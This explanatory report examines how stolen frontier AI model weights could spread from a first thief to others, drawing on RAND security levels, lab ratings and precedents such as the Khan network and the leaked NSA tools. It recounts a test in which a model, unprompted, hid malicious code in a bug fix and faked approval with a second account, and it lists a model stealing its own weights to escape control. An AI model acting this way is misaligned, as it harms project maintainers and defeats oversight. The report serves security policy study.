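# Secondary Spread of Stolen AI Model Weights: Could a Thief Weaker than a Superpower Contain Them?

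## What are model weights, and who could steal them today?

An AI model's weights are the numbers set during its training. A large language model such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude consists of a huge number of weights and an architecture, which specifies how a computer combines them with a user's words to produce an answer. Companies that build frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time, mostly keep the weights on guarded servers and let customers send requests to the model. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A thief who copies a closed model's weights has much the same thing as someone who downloads an open-weight model.

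Secondary proliferation is the spread of stolen weights from the first thief, the actor that took them from the developer, to anyone else. Someone may steal the weights again, or the first thief may sell them, give them away or publish them. Public worry about weight theft mostly concerns China, one of the two AI superpowers along with the United States. A superpower might well manage containment, which means keeping the weights from every other actor. It is much less clear whether Russia, North Korea or a criminal gang could, and the answer affects how important it is to stop them from getting the weights at all.

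### What the file gives its holder, and what it leaves out

A thief who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training, the expensive part of making a model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US research organisation RAND, focuses on weights because they condense the computing power, data and algorithmic refinements that went into a model. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the study, estimated that a thief saves at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably much more once talent and infrastructure are included, in the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. More recently, ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (December 2026) put the investment behind the most powerful models in the billions.

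Using the file costs little by comparison. The holder needs computers to run it, and RAND put the cost of running a model of GPT-4's generation at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process). The holder also needs the model's architecture, but this is harder to keep secret than the weights, and an expert might work it out from the structure of the file.

Stealing the weights also removes the developer's control over how the model is used. While a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can monitor what customers ask for, block some of it and ban accounts. Many of these controls are separate from the weights. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic offered one set of weights as two products, according to a security blogger's reading of the company's risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Fable 5 came with a broad set of classifiers,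 which are programs that screen requests and answers and block forbidden ones. Mythos 5 had narrower blocking and was available only to invited users. Anyone who stole the weights would have had Mythos 5, without the broader blocking applied to Fable 5.

Other safeguards are trained into the weights themselves, chiefly the tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who holds the weights can remove these safeguards by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on examples they choose. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* calls such guardrails trivial to remove from open-weight models, and they would be no harder to remove from a stolen model.

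A test in late July 2026 gave some evidence of what frontier models do with their safeguards off. The UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, with a live internet connection. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* recounts that ten of the runs led to action against real targets, and that 17 of the 19 separate actions came from Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model tried to hide malicious code in a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, and used a second account it controlled to fake approval for the change. It did this without being asked to attack the project, and someone who had stolen the weights could ask for such attacks directly.

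A thief who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run them. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that Liang Wenfeng, who heads the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors in July 2026 that training a frontier model would take 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips and that Huawei could offer 16,000. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so the shortage would not stop a thief from using stolen weights, but it would limit how many copies could run at once. Some of the most valuable uses need a great many copies. OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" on about eight times the effective computing power that DeepSeek has in total. A gang with a rack of servers would have far less computing power than that, but it could still use a stolen model for hacking or fraud.

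The thief also doesn't get the know-how to build the next model. RAND (2026) treats algorithmic secrets, the methods behind training, as a separate asset that needs its own protection. A thief with only the weights can adapt the stolen model by fine-tuning, but the developer's later models will surpass it.

### RAND's grades of attack and defence

RAND's 2024 study also introduced the terms that nearly everyone now uses for this problem. It sorts attacks into five grades of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and defences into five security levels (SL1 to SL5), with each level meant to stop attacks of the same-numbered grade. The budgets and team sizes below follow Dean (2025), who restates the grades in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of how advanced AI might arrive.

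| Attack | Budget and time for one operation | Comparable team | Typical actors | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Up to $1,000; several days | An individual | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted attacks | SL1: ordinary cloud services and off-the-shelf security |
| OC2 | Up to $10,000; several weeks | An individual professional | Professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs | SL2: industry best practice throughout, weights only on monitored servers |
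| OC3 | Up to $1 million; several months | About 10 experienced professionals | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: few people with access, interfaces that resist copying, two independent layers of security |
| OC4 | Up to $10 million; about a year | About 100 people with varied skills | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4: isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
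| OC5 | Up to $1 billion; several years | About 1,000 people with expertise ahead of the public state of the art | The most capable states, on their top priorities | SL5: advanced network isolation, including measures not yet feasible in 2024 |

The attack grades describe operations rather than actors. A superpower runs a few OC5 operations and many more at OC4. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. A mid-sized state's best effort may have the same grade as a superpower's routine work.

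A system that meets a given security level can only "likely" stop the attacks that level is designed for. In an example from the press release for the study (RAND, 2024), an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a company's machine-learning software, while a top state might have more than an 80 percent chance. These odds are for a single operation against a company with average security. The chance that at least one attacker succeeds is higher when many groups of the same capability try, and many would try to steal a frontier model.

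### Where the laboratories stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters, whose account ran in the Daily Sabah, could not verify the rating. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the companies' practices, agreed with it on the record. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes her telling the newspaper that the two firms are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She recommended cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and giving fewer employees access to the weights, all of which could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said that the laboratories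 "should frankly be required to do a lot more."

OpenAI replied that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, ProtoThema reports. Anthropic called defending the most powerful models a matter of national security that needs government and industry to work together. Its spokesperson added that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of staff to security work, according to *חשש בארה"ב* from the Israeli outlet ynet. The delay matches what Anthropic had told investors in October. The risk section of its share-offering document, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, describes a pause of more than a month to strengthen safeguards against weight theft.

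Anthropic had already conceded the main point. Its August 2026 risk report placed sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel attack methods outside what its protections cover, and added that no frontier developer, itself included, yet met that bar. The wording goes back at least to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which lists the excluded attackers in more detail:

- state-sponsored programmes that target the company specifically
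- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing, able to build new attacks on zero-days (flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about)
- sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have lasting access to the systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access

The last exclusion may explain the words "just below". RAND's SL3 should stop insiders as well as criminal syndicates, so a company that defends well against outside criminals but less well against its own trusted staff would rate about where the Financial Times put these two companies. Dean gave the same reason in 2025 for rating OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2, assuming that around 1,000 employees at such a company handled model weights in their daily research.

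So Anthropic's own admission supports the anonymous rating of the company. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, likewise put frontier companies at roughly SL3 and noted that Anthropic already had at least one measure from RAND's SL4 list: only pre-approved software can run on employees' devices. There is less evidence for OpenAI's rating, and the essay found much less public detail about that company.

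Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a push that the company began in April, after it judged that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Outbound traffic matters because the weights file is so large, which Dean assumes to be about two terabytes. To move that much in a month, a thief needs an average of roughly 0.8 megabytes per second, about the rate of one high-definition video stream. Nobody would notice that transfer on an open network, but it stands out on one that blocks outbound traffic by default.

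Anthropic's August report names several trends that push the opposite way, including one that affects who will try to steal weights. Rivals can copy part of a model's ability by distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. As Anthropic and others make distillation harder and check customers more closely, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

### Whether anyone has done it yet

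The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by an international group of experts, found no confirmed theft of frontier weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed case has become public since. ynet points out that the Financial Times report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had taken either company's models.

There have been near misses. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an access key and had used Mythos Preview, then among its most capable models, for about two weeks. They could send the model requests but took no weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A year earlier, the consultancy Gladstone AI said it had learned of an attack on a top US technology company's AI data centre in which intellectual property was stolen. TIME's *Exclusive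 Report*, which reported the claim, does not say what the attackers took.

The lack of publicly known thefts of frontier models may not mean that none has happened. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-grade state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that had stolen a frontier model would also have strong reason to keep the theft secret.

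### Who sits between the laboratories and a superpower

If the laboratories can stop OC3 attacks at best, any actor that can mount an OC4 operation could be the first thief. RAND's definition of OC4 covers many of the world's leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies, but it does not list countries, so identifying which ones qualify takes some inference.

Russia, North Korea and Iran are the obvious candidates. All three are adversaries of the United States with state hacking programmes, and none has a frontier AI industry. Russia is probably the strongest and might reach OC5 against a target it cared about enough. It still counts as weaker than a superpower here because it lacks the chips and developers to make full use of what it stole. The intelligence services of other mid-sized powers, including some US allies, are also candidates. They have less motive to steal,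 though a country that doubted its future access to American models might have more reason to.

Among groups outside government, the strongest criminal organisations come close. RAND puts even world-renowned ones at OC3. A true SL3 system should stop attackers of that grade, but a system just below SL3 may not. Anthropic's figure of about ten non-state groups with state-level resources suggests the company would not count on stopping all of them. The boundaries between attacker grades may also be changing, since Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes suspected state groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals all using Claude in cyber operations.

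Insiders could also steal weights, and they need no hacking team. An employee with the right access could act alone or for any of the actors above, so a bribe or a threat is the easiest route for a state with modest technical skills. Dean assumed that about 0.5 percent of the staff with access to a leading US company's secrets, or five in every 1,000, were already passing information to the other side. That figure is a guess loosely based on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project. Controls such as Anthropic's rule that a second employee must approve access to weights are meant to make any one insider less useful to a thief.

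North Korea gives some idea of what a poor state can do. RAND cites an estimate, traced to a defector's 2015 account, that the country spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. That is less than the ceiling for a single OC5 operation but enough for dozens at OC4. The estimate now looks out of date. In late October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...*, November 2026). According to Binance's own investigation, which Futurism covered the same month, the theft took months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

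By the FBI's account, North Korea has the patience and skill at deception that stealing weights would require. One theft also brought it roughly eight to sixteen times that old estimate of its yearly spending. Money alone is not enough to reach OC5, which also assumes infrastructure that a state has built over decades. Stealing weights also differs from robbing a cryptocurrency exchange, because coins can be transferred in moments, while terabytes of weights have to get past whatever limits the developer has set on outgoing data. Still, it would be odd to rate the group behind the exchange theft below OC4.

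### How the AI 2027 forecast has held up

In April 2025 Dean predicted that leading US companies would stay at SL2 until 2026 and reach SL3 during that year. The December 2026 ratings are close to that prediction, perhaps a little worse. The comparison is loose because Dean defined the levels more strictly, requiring a company to have a 95 percent chance of stopping an attacker from taking the weights within two months. Dean also expected the hard part of SL3 to be restricting high-bandwidth connections out of data centres, which is roughly what Anthropic has been doing.

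In the forecast, China steals the best American model in early 2027, which is still in the future. The theft prompts the leading US company to move to SL4. Reaching SL5 from SL3 then takes about twelve months of top-priority government effort. Dean drew partly on informal, anonymous polls of security professionals at workshops, who strongly agreed that some state would steal a frontier US model before 2030. The respondents had chosen to attend an AI security workshop, so the polls show little beyond what that group believed.

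In Dean's story, the thief is a superpower. China moves its AI work into a single development zone, isolates and monitors its researchers, and reaches SL5 a few months before the United States does. Nobody else gets the stolen weights because China guards them better than America did. This would be much harder to believe if the thief were North Korea or a ransomware gang.

### The argument in five steps

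Few authors have set out in one place the case that a weaker thief makes weight security more valuable. It runs like this.

1. An actor weaker than a superpower can steal the weights of a frontier model. Current ratings support this for anyone at OC4 and for a well-placed insider, though no confirmed case exists.
2. It will use or share what it stole. A file in a vault earns its owner nothing. To use the model, the thief has to load it onto servers and let staff work with it, and a sale or a gift puts a copy in someone else's hands outright.
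3. Its defences are poor. Skill at breaking into other people's networks does not guarantee skill at guarding one's own. The thief does have one advantage over the developer, which must keep its model online for customers around the clock: a thief could run its copy on a few machines with no outside connection.
4. Others will therefore get the weights. For this to happen, some third party has to learn or guess that the thief has them, want them, and be able to reach them. Each new holder then becomes another place from which the file can leak.
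5. So preventing the first theft is worth more than the thief's own misuse suggests. A developer that asks only what North Korea would do with its model has left out everyone who might get the model from North Korea.

The conclusion matters most for actors that could never have breached the laboratory themselves. If China can already defeat SL3, a careless thief elsewhere gives it little that it could not steal itself. But for a terrorist group or a second-rate criminal gang, a leak from the first thief may be the only way to get a frontier model before open-weight models catch up. Once they do, the argument no longer applies because, as RAND observes, there is no benefit in guarding particular copies of a model that is already public.

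## How would stolen weights pass from the first thief to others?

The first thief could pass the weights on deliberately, by selling them, giving them to an ally or publishing them. It could also lose control of them if one of its own people takes a copy or a rival intelligence service steals one. Most writing on weight security mentions this onward spread only in passing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could strip out a model's safeguards and redistribute the result at scale. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) reports that several participants at a Washington roundtable in July 2025 worried about actors who could never train a frontier model but could weaponize a stolen one. Whether such actors would get the weights depends partly on what the first thief wanted them for.

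### Reasons to share and reasons to hoard

Dave Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short essay that its author calls hastily written, gives five motives for a theft:

- to remove the safeguards and misuse the model, for mass surveillance or weapons development, for example
- to sell it to other states
- to use a model before its developer releases it
- to publish it, out of a belief that AI should be open to all
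- to escape the developer's control, where the thief is the AI model itself

A thief who wants a model before its release has the strongest reason to hoard it. Banerjee imagines OpenAI using an unreleased model that makes its AI research five times faster. A country that stole the model could speed up its own research and get ahead, but its advantage would shrink if rivals got the model too. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* likewise argues that the real risk to US interests is the theft of unreleased models. But Russia and North Korea lack the chips to catch up with a superpower this way, so they would lose less by sharing.

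A thief who wants to misuse the model is harder to predict. A spy service that uses it to find software flaws would rather have the only copy, since anyone else with the model could find the same flaws and expose them by using them. A fraud gang has less to fear from another gang's copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that thieves would face none of the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that encourage developers to deploy their models safely.

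### Selling to states and criminals

A poor state with stolen weights might sell them. Banerjee thinks some countries might pay more than $100 million, but gives three reasons to doubt that they would. First, if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the frontier, the buyer gets little that it couldn't download. Second, the buyer could not earn its money back by charging the public for access, because a state such as Russia has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices. Third, the buyer could learn the model's architecture from the weights, but not much else that would help it build a better model.

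Banerjee's two further objections concern publishing a stolen model or offering it to the public. A state would damage its diplomatic relations if the world learned that it had stolen a model from the United States. The developer could also recognise its own model, for instance by training it in advance to react to a secret passphrase. These objections are much weaker against a private sale, because it gives the developer nothing to test.

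How much each doubt matters depends on who holds the weights:

| Reason for doubt | Isolated state | Criminal group | Hacktivist (politically motivated hacker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small lead over open-weight models | Lowers the price, unless the stolen model is much better at something the buyer needs, such as hacking | Lowers the price a lot, since ordinary fraud seldom needs a frontier model | Matters little to someone who wants no payment |
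| No profit from selling access | Holds, for lack of chips | Weaker, because gangs can run models on hacked servers | Does not apply |
| Little help with AI research | Puts off buyers who build their own models, but not those who want to spy | Puts off few criminal buyers | Does not apply |
| Diplomatic cost | Small for a state already under heavy sanctions, larger if it hopes to have them lifted | None, though police may try harder | None, though prison is a risk |
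| Developer can recognise the model | Matters if investigators can also link the state to the theft | Identifies the model but not the seller | Helps, by proving that the release is genuine |

Banerjee assumes that only countries racing to build the most advanced AI would buy. If that is wrong, the market is larger, because a middle-sized state with no frontier developer could want the weights simply to use them. The point about research also needs a small correction, because *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that weights can reveal some of the innovations used to create them.

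Closed models' lead over open-weight models varies by task. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that, according to its Chinese developer Moonshot, the open-weight Kimi K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. If so, a buyer who wanted a model for that task would have no reason to buy stolen weights for either of those two models.

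High running costs could further lower the price of stolen weights. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord supposes that training stays at about GPT-4's level while the computing power needed to run a model grows a hundredfold. Anyone who wanted to use a stolen model on the scale of today's leading models would then spend far more on running it than the theft had saved on training. But training costs have kept rising since GPT-4, so theft still saves a lot. Running costs also matter less to a buyer who needs only a few copies for a few valuable uses, such as breaking into banks.

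Criminals can buy stolen access to a model that still runs on its developer's servers, which is cheaper than buying and running stolen weights. Google researchers found a service called Jet Night that offers unlimited use of what it says are the most advanced models for about $60 a month, against $100 to $250 for a comparable legitimate subscription, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes another service, Poison Claude, which pools accounts that come with free credits and charges 5 to 15 percent of the official price. Few gangs would pay for the weights, and for servers to run them on, when they could use the model at these prices.

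But the developer can still monitor and block requests made through stolen access, and that access can end suddenly. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims noticed the break-ins and cancelled their keys. The criminals most likely to want weights are those whose requests the developer would block.

Someone who sells the file creates a competitor, because the buyer can copy it and resell it. The seller can charge one buyer a high price for exclusive possession, or keep the file and rent out access. In 2026 a gang called TeamPCP tried an exclusive sale of about five gigabytes of source code stolen from the French developer Mistral. It asked for $25,000 or the nearest offer, invited Mistral itself to bid, and threatened to publish everything if nobody bought within a week, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. Mistral said the data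 was not part of its core code, and its notice on the attack behind the breach, *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages*, says the attack reached a developer's device but not the company's infrastructure. The low price is therefore weak evidence of what weights would fetch.

A buyer of stolen weights can't check that the seller has deleted its own copy, so it can't be sure that paying for exclusive access will secure it. That distrust is probably the biggest obstacle to a large sale between criminals. States that deal with each other regularly have more to lose by cheating.

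### Gifts, barter and the Khan network

A state could also give the weights to an ally whose support it wants, or to a proxy group that attacks its enemies while letting the state deny involvement. It could trade them for something it lacks, such as oil, weapons or chips. It would hold back mainly for fear that the recipient would leak the file or turn the model against it. A cautious state could instead keep the weights on its own servers and let the ally send requests to the model, as AI companies do with their customers.

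The best-known precedent for this kind of onward transfer is the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. Braun and Chyba (2004), in *Proliferation Rings*, reconstructed its history from open sources, including many press reports that cite unnamed officials, so some details are uncertain. Khan had worked at a Dutch plant of Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. Urenco's centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope needed for reactors and bombs. In 1975 Khan took design information and a list of component suppliers to Pakistan, where his laboratory used them to build two centrifuge models, the P-1 and the more capable P-2.

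Three other countries then got the technology from Pakistan:

- **Iran** bought two containers of surplus Pakistani centrifuge equipment in 1994 and 1995 for $3 million, according to Khan's associate Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who admitted to the sale.
- **North Korea** appears to have paid in missiles. It provided Pakistan with its Nodong missile, and in 1998, when Pakistan was short of hard currency, Khan's laboratory reportedly began sending it centrifuge blueprints and components.
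- **Libya** spent an estimated $100 million on what was meant to become a complete enrichment plant. A Malaysian firm made centrifuge parts, and the network shipped them through Dubai to hide their destination.

Libya also bought a workable nuclear weapon design, probably based on one that China had tested and then given to Pakistan in the 1980s. If so, Pakistan's chief centrifuge engineer sold Libya a design that China had meant for an ally. China could not have prevented the sale by guarding its own copy, because it had no control over Pakistan's.

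It is still unclear how far Pakistan's government was involved. In a televised confession in February 2004, Khan said that no government official had ever authorised the activities (Arms Control Association, *Closing Pandora's Box*). *Dr. Khan's Nuclear WalMart* (Clary, 2004) quotes him as saying that they began "at my behest." But the exchange with North Korea gave Pakistan a missile, which is hard to explain as one man's private business. If Khan was telling the truth, the official a government puts in charge of a stolen technology can pass it on even when the government has decided to keep it.

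Khan's network began as a way to buy parts for Pakistan. A think-tank dossier quoted by the Independent Institute found that exporting paid the network's European members much better, and that many of them stayed on when Khan switched to it. A hacking group that already works with brokers and money launderers could similarly start selling a model after stealing it.

The comparison fails in one important way because files, unlike centrifuges, don't need factories. By Braun and Chyba's figures, producing enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb takes 1,000 to 1,500 P-1 centrifuges running for a year. These machines need precision parts, which customs officers and intelligence services can look for. A load of aluminium tubes for North Korea got no further than Egypt, and in October 2003 a search of the ship *BBC China* in an Italian harbour found parts for several thousand of Libya's centrifuges.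 A stolen model is already finished when it arrives, and although its new owner needs chips to run it, these are ordinary commercial goods that it may already own or be able to rent.

Khan's customers also needed parts and advice after they had the designs, so he could keep charging them. Someone who buys weights may never need the seller again, so a thief who wants a steady income has more reason than Khan did to keep the weights private and charge for access.

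### Publishing the weights

Publication would end containment at once, and it takes only one person with a copy and an internet connection. Banerjee suggests that hacktivists might publish the weights because they believe in open-source software. Banerjee considers it very unlikely that such weak attackers could steal weights from a laboratory unless cyber conditions strongly favoured attack, and thinks states would be the more frightening thieves even then. That comparison leaves out that hacktivists who published the weights would give them to every state and gang, including those that had tried and failed to steal them.

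A state might publish stolen weights to cause disruption. Hamza Chaudry of the Future of Life Institute, in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists roundtable, lists damage to a developer's reputation among the possible motives for theft. Russia could not make full use of an American model, but it could wipe out much of the model's commercial value by publishing the weights, perhaps through a front group that claimed responsibility. However, this would also arm Ukraine and Russia's own criminals, which gives Russia a good reason not to do it. A gang might publish the weights because nobody paid, as TeamPCP threatened to do.

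Versions without safeguards would soon follow. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. The platform took down one that its makers had marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remain. Taking a model down also does not delete copies that people have already downloaded.

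### Why using the model makes it harder to keep

Even a thief who never shares the weights could lose control of them by using them. A copy in a safe is easy to guard, but running the model takes servers, operators, probably contractors and perhaps rented chips abroad, and the weights could leak through any of them.

The operation could be small. Suppose that a model has 2 trillion weights, each taking up one byte (8 bits). The file is then 2 terabytes, the size Dean assumed for a frontier model. A server with eight chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, holds 1,128 gigabytes. Two servers can hold the weights and leave about 256 gigabytes for the working memory the model needs to answer requests. A careful thief could keep both servers in a locked room with no outside connection.

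The file is also quick to copy. At 1 gigabit per second, a common speed for an office network, 2 terabytes takes about 4.4 hours. At 10 gigabits per second, it takes about 27 minutes. Someone could copy the weights to a pocket-sized drive during a single night shift.

A small team of hackers could run the model on two servers. A thief who wanted to attack thousands of targets, or sell access to thousands of customers, would need many more servers and would probably have to spread them across different locations. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights while a model is running, notes that legitimate companies tend to train models on tightly controlled, purpose-built clusters, but also serve them from rented chips, shared data centres and distant sites. A thief who was short of chips would depend even more on other people's machines.

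Some of those machines might be hijacked. Criminal and state-linked groups already break into companies' cloud servers and run their own AI models there at the victim's expense, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting. One case involved a Chinese espionage group. But anyone who ran stolen frontier weights this way would leave a full copy on the victim's server, where security staff or another intruder might find it. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to keep data encrypted in memory, would reduce the danger, but Chaudry notes that it is still maturing for large groups of chips. A thief on hacked servers would also have to use whatever hardware was there.

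Contractors are another weak point. According to the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, China got many of the plans for the American F-35 fighter by breaking into some of the less secure companies on the project and using that access to reach others. A state that asked private firms to run a stolen model would take the same risk.

A thief who sells access over the internet also has to advertise, so customers, the developer and every intelligence service that reads criminal forums would learn that someone had the model. Mistakes in the service could reveal more. The Hacker News reports that a configuration error at Poison Claude let researchers see that it had 881 users.

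### Insiders who take a copy

Anyone who can read the file can steal it, and the first thief's staff have much the same motives to do so as a laboratory's staff. They might be short of money, disagree with their employer, or want something to offer a foreign government in return for asylum. Even a small fraction of Banerjee's $100 million would change the life of a Russian officer or a gang's systems administrator.

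In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nevo calculates the risk for a laboratory whose chief executive is 98 percent sure that each of 50 employees won't leak the weights. If all 50 have access, the chance of at least one leak is about 64 percent (1 − 0.98^50). With only ten people, it falls to 18 percent. But for a gang that can trust each of its ten members only 90 percent, it is 65 percent. The trust figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that each person decides independently, but it shows that a small team is safe only if its members are very reliable.

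Khan may have been this kind of insider twice. He took the designs out of Urenco and, if his confession was true, later passed on Pakistan's technology without permission.

The thief could reduce the risk by letting operators use the model without giving them access to the weights. RAND (2024) notes that most uses of a model do not require full access to its weights, and recommends interfaces that resist copying. Restricting access should be simpler for a thief with two servers in a locked room than for a company with hundreds of researchers working to improve the model. But someone still has to install the weights and repair the machines. A police state can watch and threaten those few people in ways that a company cannot, while a gang may have little power over a member who disappears with a copy.

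### Theft by a rival service

Another intelligence service could steal the weights from the first thief. Finding out that the thief has them may be the hardest part if the thief has told nobody, but large services often break into networks before they know exactly what they want from them. Nevo describes the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019 and which investigators attribute to Russian foreign intelligence. The attackers hid a backdoor in a software update that 18,000 organisations installed, then chose more than 200 of them to exploit, and went unnoticed for about 14 months. A service with similar access to Russian or Iranian networks might find a stolen model while looking for something else.

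Stealing information from someone who has already collected it can also be easier than collecting it directly. Nevo points out that capable hackers can break into the channels researchers use to report software flaws, and so receive a steady supply of other people's discoveries. A country that could not get past Anthropic's defences might find it easier to steal the weights from a thief who had.

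A middle-sized power that cannot steal the weights from the developer has the most to gain from getting the first thief's copy, because it cannot ask the developer for them either. The United States presumably could ask, but it would still want to know who else had a copy.

The thief's best defence is to keep the model on a few offline machines and tell almost nobody about it. A rival would then need some reason to suspect that the machines existed before it could recruit someone with physical access to them.

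## Have stolen cyber weapons or leaked models spread beyond their first holder?

Nobody has documented stolen frontier weights passing from a thief to someone else. The closest evidence comes from stolen hacking tools and from leaks of smaller models. Like weights, hacking tools are files that take skill and money to develop. Their makers try to keep them secret, and anyone with a copy can use them. Many are exploits, programs that use a flaw in other software to break into a computer. In several cases investigators have worked out who made a tool, who had it next and roughly how long that took.

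### The NSA tools and the attacks of 2017

In mid-August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers invited the public to bid for "cyber weapons" made by the Equation Group, the security industry's name for what researchers believe is a hacking unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021), a study for the security firm Check Point, gives a timeline of what followed. On 8 January 2017 the group published a list of its files, which showed that it held some of the NSA's best Windows exploits. Microsoft cancelled its February round of security updates and fixed many of the flaws on 14 March. The order of events suggests somebody had warned the company. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published the exploits themselves, including EternalBlue, which could break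 into Windows computers over a network.

The WannaCry attack began on 12 May, 28 days later. WannaCry was ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. It used EternalBlue to spread between computers. Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017), posted two days into the attack, said that the exploits had been stolen from the NSA. US prosecutors later charged a North Korean programmer over the attack. According to the Justice Department's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*, WannaCry infected hundreds of thousands of computers and badly affected Britain's National Health Service. Officials estimated that it hit victims in more than 150 countries and caused hundreds of millions of dollars in damage, if not billions.

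NotPetya followed on 27 June, 74 days after publication. Microsoft's *New ransomware, old techniques* (2017) traces some of the first infections to an update for Ukrainian tax software. The company counted more than 12,500 affected machines in Ukraine and found infections in 64 other countries. In 2020 a US grand jury indicted six Russian military intelligence officers, some of them for building NotPetya. Three victims together lost nearly $1 billion, according to the Justice Department's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*. One of them, a Pennsylvania hospital network, lost access to its most important computer systems for about a week. Estimates of the worldwide cost run as high as $10 billion, according to CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks*.

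The leaked tools do not account for all of that damage. NotPetya used two of the NSA exploits, but it also stole passwords from infected machines and used them to log in to others, so it could spread to computers that had the March update. WannaCry's victims had not installed the fix for the flaw it used, which had been available for 59 days. Without the leak, Russia would probably still have attacked Ukraine that summer by other means.

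North Korea and Russia, two of the most likely candidates to steal a frontier model, got American hacking tools without having to break into the NSA. They only had to download what another thief had published.

### Copies in use before the leak

Outsiders besides the Shadow Brokers also had NSA tools. *Buckeye*, a May 2019 report by the security company Symantec, describes attacks by a group of that name. CERT-EU (2019), the cybersecurity team for the EU's institutions, identifies the group as Chinese. On 31 March 2016, more than a year before the big Shadow Brokers release, Buckeye used an exploit tool to install a version of DoublePulsar, an NSA backdoor, on a target's network in Hong Kong. An hour later it used the same tool against an educational institution in Belgium.

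Symantec does not know how Buckeye got the backdoor. Its researchers think the group may have rebuilt it from network traffic it recorded during an NSA attack. Buckeye's version differed from the one the Shadow Brokers later published, and the group never used the NSA's program for managing its tools, which suggests Buckeye had only part of the collection. The researchers found less support for a break-in at an NSA server or a leak by an insider.

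If Symantec is right, the NSA lost the tool by using it. Model weights would not normally leak this way, because a hacker who uses a model to plan an attack sends the victim only the resulting emails or malicious code. The weights stay on the hacker's own servers.

Buckeye seemed to disappear in mid-2017, and US prosecutors charged three alleged members that November. But someone kept using its exploit tool and its version of DoublePulsar, alongside different malware, until at least September 2018. Symantec could not tell whether Buckeye had passed the tools to an associated group or secretly kept operating. Someone was still developing the exploit tool in March 2019, eleven days after Microsoft fixed the last of the flaws it relied on.

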